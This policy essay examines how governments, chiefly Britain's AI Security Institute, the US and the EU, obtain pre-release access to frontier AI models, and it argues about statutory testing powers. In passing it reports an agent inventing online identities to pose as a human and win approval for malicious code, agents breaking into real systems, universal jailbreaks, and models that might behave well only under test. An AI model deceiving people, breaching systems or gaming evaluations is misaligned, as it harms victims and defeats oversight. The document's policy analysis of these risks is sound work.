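The clearest example of early access leading to a public warning came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and AISI's tests found it markedly better at cyberattacks than earlier models. On 15 April, about a week after the announcement, ministers told business leaders of the result in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) and urged them to change how they protected themselves. Anthropic did not release the model widely, so a government that had waited for it to go on general sale would have had nothing to test.

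AISI has also found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The same kind of cooperation led to CAISI's discovery of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and to the universal jailbreaks that OpenAI and Anthropic used to strengthen their filters. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's job as working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems are widely used (quoted in Computer Weekly, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*).

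The best-known measure of progress is the time AISI's testers need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, says this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations. An increase of that size would turn a ten-minute job into one of nearly seven hours, which might deter a casual user but probably not a determined group. Computer Weekly adds that protections varied wildly between systems.

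It is also unclear how much of this improvement came from AISI. Developers have their own testers and their own reasons to improve safeguards, and the 40-fold figure does not separate the institute's contribution from theirs. The figure does show that AISI had enough access, over enough model generations, to measure the change. AISI's count of the vulnerabilities it found has a similar limit, since it does not show how many the companies fixed.

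Voluntary access has not stopped AISI from publishing findings that embarrass developers. On 4 August 2026 it disclosed the cyber test in which agents acted against real people and organisations. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and one of them invented online identities to pose as a human and get approval for malicious code, according to The Indian Express. Narayan said the versions AISI tested were not publicly available and that the institute existed to identify new behaviour of this kind.

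Both companies had a reason to punish that sort of publicity. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks later. Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model, but the timing alone does not show that the report was the cause.

### The American version

The US government also relies on voluntary review. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Officials would also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Senator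 Budd's office (2026).

The administration presents this as a way to protect national security without holding back American companies. The order's title is "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", and Trump has rejected worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

Companies have cooperated, though perhaps not only because they wanted to. On 26 June OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it at first to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities (teiss, *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then reportedly agreed to work with the government on future releases (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*).

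When the US government asks a developer for voluntary access, the developer therefore knows what the government can do if it refuses, so the American experience is weak evidence that agreements work on goodwill alone. The British government has no comparable power over the same companies.

The broadest American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. NDTV Profit reported in *‘Robust Internal Control’* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that broke it might anger the president or lose public trust, but the accord has no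 legal force, so the government could not take the company to court for breaking it.

The accord's reported terms leave most of the checking to companies and their auditors, and CAISI is in a weak position to do more. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent director, according to the Associated Press. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence.

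The public also learns very little from the American arrangements. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Senator Budd's office asked in June about reports that someone had ordered it to stop. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing models. ARI (2026) released their letter, which objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. The signatories came from both left and right, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A statute could require access and still keep the results secret, but Parliament or Congress would at least have to debate who sees the findings.

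A review before release also misses internal deployment. America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* notes that companies use their best models internally for months before anyone outside learns of them. America First Policy Institute supports the administration's use of national security powers over AI releases, so this criticism does not come only from people who want more regulation.

### Refusals and interruptions since 2024

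Doubts about the British agreements surfaced within months of the Bletchley summit. In 2024 Politico reported that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that, if true, this would undermine the institute's mission. Computer Weekly reports that the committee asked the government to say:

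- which unreleased models AISI had tested, how, and with what results
- whether the developers had changed anything as a result, or had declined to make a change that AISI requested
- which models AISI had been unable to get, and why
- which developers had refused access, and how they justified it

Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether it had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide, and got no reply. The committee said a refusal would contravene the reported agreement at Bletchley, but the 2023 promises were worded so loosely that it would have been hard to prove a company had broken them. For example, a developer that offered a model two days before launch could claim to have kept its promise.

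Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that even when developers provide a model, outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. This finding covers outside evaluators in general, and AISI may well get better terms than most, but the agreements do not guarantee that.

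The next documented gap in access came on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The partners included some American organisations but not AISI. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

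AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about this to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He stressed that AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as writing that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry.

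De Zoete's defence is partly reasonable, since an institute can learn a lot about the state of the technology without testing every model. But Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and came from a line of models that AISI had already found unusually capable at cyberattack, so it was one of the models a cyber tester would most want to see.

MPs were already worried about the voluntary system. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. Three days later, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July to meet AISI, waited almost two months for an answer and then been given a date when Parliament would not be sitting. Two years after the science committee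 asked for a list of tests and refusals, MPs still relied largely on letters and press reports to learn which models AISI could access.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US authorities had reviewed them. The two companies had launched new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, two days before the report. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

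CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that American officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The concern is serious, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that holds it adds to the risk of leaks or misuse, and a government may want to repair its own networks first. But this justifies only a delay of fixed length, and the public accounts of the request mention no deadline.

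RUSI's analysts see such decisions as part of a wider change in how governments treat frontier models. RUSI uses the term "securitisation" for the process by which officials come to treat an issue as an existential threat, which justifies exceptional measures and leaves decisions to fewer people. Voluntary access is vulnerable to this because a government can cut an ally off without first having to change any formal procedure.

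### A company's refusal and a government's instruction

AISI may lose access because a developer refuses it or because the developer's government intervenes. A British law could deal with a developer's refusal much more easily than with a government's intervention.

If a developer refuses access for its own reasons, perhaps to save time before a launch or keep a method secret, a penalty gives it an incentive to comply. Publicity might do the same, which is why the science committee wanted ministers to name companies that refused. Politico's 2024 reports appear to describe this kind of problem, since they concerned developers' failure to provide models and not an order from Washington.

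The September request, by contrast, made the companies choose between withholding models from AISI and displeasing the White House, according to a Politico report cited in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A British fine would have made withholding the models more expensive, but the US government had shown in June that it could cut a developer off from all its foreign users, so most American companies would probably pay the fine. The remedy for such an instruction is an agreement between the British and US governments.

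Mythos 5.1 is harder to classify. Early reports said that Anthropic had declined to submit it, which sounds like the company's own decision. But Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, as enikos.gr also reports. This suggests that the government had a say from the start. Mint concluded that Anthropic appeared to have followed the White House's request, but Politico reported that request more than three weeks after the launch, so it may have come after the decision.

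Anthropic's other actions also suggest that it was not objecting to outside scrutiny in general. According to Semafor, on 9 September it promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. That institute was apparently METR, which is American.

A senior US official told Politico that review before sharing had been the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before release could be consistent with that policy if US agencies had already finished reviewing the model. The official's account would then mean that AISI had for some time received models only after US agencies had reviewed them, without the public knowing.

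A legal right might have helped modestly with Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding the model. A statute could require a company that withholds a model to state the reason in writing and say whether a government told it to. Ministers would then know at once whether to press the company or the US government.

### Access restored by diplomacy

On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said Britain had worked with the US government and the developers to retain access, in settings ranging from a gathering of AI companies that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to talks at the United Nations in New York. NDTV Profit described the outcome as a reversal of a US policy that had required White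 House approval first.

Supporters of voluntary access can fairly say that the system recovered. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, far less time than Parliament would need to pass a law or a court to decide a dispute. Diplomacy also dealt with the White House, whose request had caused the problem. A British access law could not have cancelled that request, and trying to fine American companies for obeying their own government might have made the talks harder.

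But if an institute normally gets a model four weeks before launch, a 17-day interruption takes up more than half of its testing time. Access returned too late for pre-release testing of the models launched on 22 September. The 17 days also seem to be counted from Politico's report. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement gives 41 days.

How much access AISI regained is also uncertain. The only model Narayan named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not list all the models under test and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI may well have received the OpenAI and Anthropic models too, but the announcement does not confirm this.

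Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on technology from elsewhere had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. In his speech, he also promised to reduce Britain's dependence on foreign technology. The government is spending £1.6 billion on British AI companies and hardware, which might eventually give it more bargaining power but will not get AISI access to American models in the short term.

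The solution may not be easy to repeat. Britain's AISI is the best-funded institute of its kind, and Britain has unusually close ties to Washington, yet restoring access still took a cabinet-level minister, a royal gathering and meetings at the United Nations. Institutes in smaller countries could not count on the same treatment, and Britain might not get it again during a trade dispute or after an AISI report that the White House disliked.

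The October episode is therefore evidence for using diplomacy to deal with a foreign government's instruction, but it provides little evidence about what to do when a developer itself decides to refuse. The two governments also still have no public rules for the next new model. They could agree on a public limit to how long an American review may delay AISI's access, such as ten working days. The United States would still have time to secure its own systems, and AISI would know when to treat a delay as a refusal.

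## The case for a national law that compels access

Supporters of a national access law worry more about developers that choose to withhold a model than about delays caused by a government, which a time limit on American reviews would help to address. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when a company and the government disagree about safety. Voluntary cooperation is also likely to be least reliable for the most worrying models, because their developers have the most to lose from a test.

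A developer that expects a good result has little to lose from a test and gets free expert advice. If its own staff have found something alarming, the same test could lead to bad publicity or a postponed launch. Suppose a company values AISI's help and goodwill at £5 million and would lose £100 million by postponing. It gains from cooperating as long as it puts the chance of postponement below 5%. If the chance were 40%, its expected loss would be £40 million, which is £35 million more than the benefit, and it would refuse on commercial grounds alone. A penalty of more than £35 million for refusing would reverse that decision.

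Real companies also care about safety and their reputations. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra despite the model's skill at cyberattacks, so developers do not always hide worrying models. But years of cooperation over less dangerous models are weak evidence of what a company would do with one it considered seriously dangerous.

Governments can also withdraw access because they are worried about a model. According to RUSI, the American export directive of June 2026 came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and followed a dispute over a possible flaw in the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to make sure it complied. A British statute would not have helped in this case, or with the White House's request in September.

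British ministers have long preferred to regulate AI where people use it. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that this was right for the "vast majority" of systems, according to Westminster Brief. A health regulator can judge whether a hospital uses a diagnostic tool properly. But neither the regulator nor the hospital can test the underlying model with its filters off, and only the developer can retrain it. Narayan's wording allows exceptions, and a few frontier models would be the obvious ones.

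### What the parliamentary committees propose

Two committees called for legislation in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, recommended a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. It found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. Most of the harms it describes, such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners, come from systems already in use, so a law written to prevent them would not necessarily give AISI access to an unreleased model.

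The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, published on 18 November as HC 689, is closer to the subject. It asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a statutory regulator separate from AISI. SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, summarises the powers that the committee wants the regulator to have:

- to require independent verification of a developer's safety claims
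- to pause high-risk training and testing
- to delay or prohibit deployment
- to suspend a service whose risks nobody can control

Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The duties would apply during development as well as after release, so they could cover the internal deployment that AISI mostly does not see.

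The developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee considered this insufficient because the companies use different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own models meet them. It also wants ministers to seek an international agreement that covers model access, but says those negotiations must not delay domestic safeguards.

### Compulsory access in other countries

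In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, not in CAISI. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. It would ban the deployment of a covered model unless the developer complied, and the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

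Congress could instead make CAISI testing compulsory but leave release decisions to developers, who could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Companies would probably accept this more readily because it limits how long they have to wait. It would still guarantee CAISI access to every covered model. But CAISI's budget is small, and if several companies submitted models in the same month, some might be released before CAISI had finished testing them.

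South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis and a list of tasks, but the minister of science holds the power to investigate. Developers whose models pass a computing threshold must assess and manage the risks and report the results to the minister. If the minister suspects a breach, officials can demand documents, enter a company's offices and inspect its records, and the minister can then order the company to stop or correct the violation.

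This gives South Korean officials firmer rights than AISI has, but it does not give the institute a routine right to test each new model before release. The maximum fine is 30 million won (less than £20,000), which would not deter the hypothetical company described above.

Australia announced a broader scheme on 10 November 2026, some weeks after an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that frontier developers operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce both duties. The scheme still needs legislation.

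### What the law would have to specify

British regulators already use most of the powers an access law would need. The table gives one possible version of each clause, with illustrative figures in the middle column.

| Clause | Possible rule | Similar British power |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the right | AISI demands access and a regulator punishes refusal | Air accident investigators can compel evidence, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines |
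| Which developers | Those whose models pass a threshold that ministers set and can update | Ministers set the thresholds for the strictest duties in the Online Safety Act |
| Trigger | Planned release, major internal use, a material change or a serious incident | Buyers must notify the government before completing takeovers in sensitive sectors |
| What to hand over | The model with filters on and off, computing for tests, records and interviews | Health and safety inspectors can take equipment away, test it and question staff |
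| Time limits | Five working days to provide access, then 30 for testing | The government has 30 working days to clear a notified takeover or call it in for review |
| Confidentiality | A criminal offence for officials who leak what they learn | Officials who disclose firms' confidential information can go to prison under financial services law |
| Appeal | A tribunal hears appeals, but urgent tests continue meanwhile | The Information Commissioner can demand urgent information without waiting for an appeal |
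| Penalty | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue | Ofcom can fine an online service £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

Setting the threshold is difficult because any single measure leaves a gap. A computing threshold is easy to check but misses a small model that is unusually good at one dangerous task. A capability threshold would cover that model, but no one would know the law applied until someone had tested it. Parliament could combine the two by requiring developers to notify AISI of every model above a fairly low computing threshold and letting AISI choose which to test in full. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends leaving technical details such as thresholds and model access out of the main statute, so that officials can update them as the technology changes.

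The trigger for access also has to keep pace with model progress. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. That rate means about a fivefold increase each year, so an annual inspection would miss a great deal. But companies update their models constantly, and a duty to resubmit after every change would overwhelm AISI. The law could instead require resubmission after a material change, defined as, for example, a new ability to use tools, a weaker filter or a large jump in a test score.

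If the law set a general duty to provide whatever AISI reasonably needs to assess a serious risk, followed by a list of examples, lawyers could not argue that a filter's training examples are not safety documentation. AISI might not always need a copy of the model. Ofcom, for example, can use an information notice to require an online service to test its algorithms and let officials watch the results remotely. Financial regulators can order a skilled-person review, in which an outside expert chosen or approved by the regulator examines a firm at the firm's expense.

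A developer could use up much of a 30-day testing period by supplying a login that does not work, so the period should start only once AISI confirms that it has full access. AISI would also need a deadline, or it could delay a release indefinitely by failing to finish. One extension, with written reasons, would probably be enough.

The penalty has to deter false answers as well as refusals. In 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for giving it inaccurate data about parental controls. A similar fine would do little to deter a frontier developer, but the 10% limit would allow a fine of £1 billion for a company with revenue of £10 billion. The Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom require a company to name a senior manager, who can be prosecuted if the company fails to answer properly. A separate legal problem is whether a British authority could collect the fine or prosecute the manager if the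 company and the manager are both in California.

### Institute or regulator

The Tony Blair Institute thinks AISI should become an independent technical body but not a regulator, because regulatory powers would threaten the trust it depends on. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to make AISI the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The group points out that the government had already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing.

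A single body that both tests models and regulates developers could act faster, since the people who found a dangerous fault could order the company to fix it. But they would have to defend their own findings in court, and AISI's researchers might spend more time on evidence for lawyers and less on new tests. A body that licenses models may also become reluctant to admit that it missed something in one it approved.

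If a separate regulator held every power, as HC 689 broadly proposes, AISI would have to persuade it to demand access to a model before testing could begin. The regulator would need staff who understood the request, and both bodies would compete for the same few experts.

A better division of powers could follow the British approach to air accidents. Investigators can enter a crash site, seize evidence and require witnesses to answer questions, but they can only recommend changes, and other authorities decide what to enforce. AISI could have a similar right to obtain models and records, and the regulator could fine companies that refuse and decide whether to stop a release. AISI would still need some independence from ministers, who might otherwise ask it to leave a company alone during a trade negotiation.

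Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that in the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single regulator, the Office for Cyber Resilience. The government rejected Lord Birt's proposal.

### Whether compulsion would end candour

Critics of compulsion expect it to end the informal help that developers now give AISI. They think a company would answer the questions in a notice and volunteer nothing else.

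A law can reduce this risk by limiting what officials may do with the answers. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommended barring regulators from imposing penalties based on certain information that companies must report, though regulators could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman. British law has had a narrower protection since 1974. When a health and safety inspector compels someone to answer a question, prosecutors cannot use the answer against that person. An AI law should probably protect a company from fines based on its own disclosures but not from an order to repair the fault, since the company could otherwise report a danger and leave it unfixed.

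Aviation offers some evidence that a legal duty to report is compatible with candour. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, but promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, recorded 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The effect on AI developers might be smaller, because the controllers were individuals who feared for their jobs, whereas a company also has products and a share price to protect.

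A company can still cheat on a test that the law requires. American law required Volkswagen to have its diesel cars tested for emissions, and the company installed software that recognised the test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions from cars on the road. A developer compelled to give access could likewise supply a model that behaves unusually well for AISI, so AISI would need to compare it with the version that customers or staff use.

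Voluntary access does not guarantee that companies will be candid. According to SCL, former employees told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that contracts and financial pressures discourage staff from raising concerns. An access law that protects whistleblowers might give AISI some information that companies now withhold.

Another objection is that developers would release their models later in Britain, or not at all. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI access law, so other rules or ordinary business reasons must explain at least some of the delays. The EU's higher figure may partly reflect its AI law, but a gap of four percentage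 points is a modest drawback if the tests catch a serious fault.

### What the British government has committed to

The government has moved towards legislation but has not promised a right of access. In October 2025 an MP asked ministers to assess the effect of making pre-deployment testing compulsory. Narayan answered by describing AISI's voluntary work, which had covered more than 30 models, according to Westminster Brief. On 23 September 2026 he wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

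In his October speech, the UK's AI minister promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has called for statutory access since 2024, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that the reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services that suffer an attack, not on AI companies (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*).

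On 19 October, a week after the speech, the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would update the cyber rules for essential services, which twelve regulators enforce, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*. It would also bring data centres and managed IT providers under those rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

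Commentators disagree about how far the amendment goes. Smith reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and sanction companies that do not comply. On her reading, a developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents, writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He thinks this is too narrow because reporting near misses remains voluntary. He recounts that when Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

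Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, which is closer to Miller's reading. It also reports that secondary legislation and an industry consultation will follow, so the extent of the power may depend on rules that ministers have yet to write. Even on Smith's reading, the clause is part of a cyber security law, so it would be an awkward basis for testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon.

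On 1 December the bill was still "upcoming", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The day before, Burnham had told MPs he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement on its safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models, an offer they can still decline.

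## The European Union's existing powers to demand access

In the European Union, a developer that refuses an evaluation risks a large fine, and the European Commission can ultimately take its model off the market, whereas a developer can turn down the British government's offer of an evaluation and still sell its models in Britain. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks.

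The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which also represents the EU in the international network of institutes. The Office therefore both tests models and regulates their developers, two jobs that British MPs want separate bodies to do. National authorities supervise most other AI products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this division of enforcement a hybrid model.

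The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that a serious fault could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's American bill. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the AI Office should hear about a large model before its release. Developers must also test these models for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

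### From first suspicion to a fine

In the invented example of Heron, a hospital abroad reported a break-in by one of the company's agents. Suppose the hospital is in Lyon and the company sells Heron in the EU. The table shows how the Commission could get from the hospital's report to a fine for refusing access. The dates are illustrative, but the 21 days the company has to reply are the legal minimum.

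| Date | What happens | Condition in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2027 | The hospital reports the break-in | None |
| 3 September | The scientific panel sends a "qualified alert" (Article 90) | A majority of its members suspect a concrete risk at EU level and give reasons |
| 10 September | The Commission requests test results and incident logs (Article 91) | It needs them to assess compliance, and it states its purpose and a deadline |
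| 8 October | The company sends the test results but not the logs | The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer |
| 22 October | The Commission demands access to Heron (Article 92) | It has consulted the member states' AI Board, and either the answers were insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 5 November | The deadline passes, and the company has supplied only the public version | The demand specified the technical means, components and time limit |
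| 16 November | The Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings (Article 101) | It has grounds to think that the company failed to give access |
| 7 December | The company's written reply is due | The company gets at least 21 days |
| 27 January 2028 | The Commission fines the company | The failure was intentional or negligent, and the fine is proportionate |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* states that an alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The Commission can also act without an alert. The Commission has opened a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and companies that build products on a model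 have their own complaints channel.

The Commission could have demanded access to Heron in September without first requesting any documents. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it must find a company's answers insufficient before it evaluates a model to check compliance, but it can skip that step if it is investigating a systemic risk. It must consult the AI Board in either case, but the Board has no veto.

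Before demanding access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company explains its tests and safeguards. It can also hold one before requesting a remedy, and if the company then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. These dialogues leave room for the informal cooperation that supporters of voluntary access value, but the Commission can still impose penalties.

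The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out what can follow an evaluation. If the tests of Heron raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission could tell the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model, where this is "necessary and appropriate". These measures are legally termed requests, but a company that ignores one faces the same maximum fine as a company that refuses access. A recall could not retrieve weights that the developer had already published.

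Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights found in EU product law. The Commission must give reasons for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a response, though it can act faster in an emergency. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer can submit up to 50 pages of argument, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the confidential evidence. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

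The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. The article mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but it expressly authorises only fines. A rich developer might pay a single fine rather than give examiners access to a model, so the threat of losing European customers may matter more.

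### How an evaluation works

The Act lets the Commission request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query the model, or through other technical means, including source code, but it does not mention weights. The Commission supplied the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which it adopted on 20 July 2026. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

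Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can now ask for:

- the source code and the weights
- any access that the company gives its own employees
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running

This is white-box access, and on paper it goes well beyond what most outside evaluators get from developers. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity so that a developer cannot obstruct a test by limiting the computing available for it. It can also make the developer switch off logs of the Commission's tests, because a company could otherwise study the questions and train its next model to pass them.

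The rules do not specifically mention a version of the model with the safety filters off. If employees have one, the right to employee-level access should cover it. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a company produce such a version for the test.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, and whether they can keep the material secure. The developer can object to an expert it considers unqualified or biased. These precautions are sensible, but many of the people best able to test frontier models have recently worked with a developer, so the Commission may have few candidates.

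The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to, for example, health or safety. This power could shorten the Heron case considerably. But it comes from the Commission's own implementing rules, and the Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not mention it. A developer might argue in court that legislators never gave the Commission this power.

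The draft was open for comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026, and reactions to it reflected these competing concerns. The law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) pointed to the draft's broad access powers and tightly structured defence rights. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* because it gave the Commission and developers more legal certainty.

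### What the powers leave out

The articles on general-purpose models do not give the Commission a right to enter a developer's premises or interview its staff. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, clarified the AI Office's on-site inspection powers, but only in Article 75 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). That article concerns AI systems (finished products such as chatbots), including those that a developer builds on its own model.

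A European Parliament summary describes the power as covering "all necessary remote or on-site inspections" of systems within the AI Office's remit. An earlier draft from the member states compared it to competition law and included access to premises, documents, employees and data, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments under these rules.

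Inspectors might therefore be able to visit a developer's Dublin office to examine its chatbot, but they could not use the same power to follow the training of its next model. If the training took place in California, they would also face limits on acting in another country.

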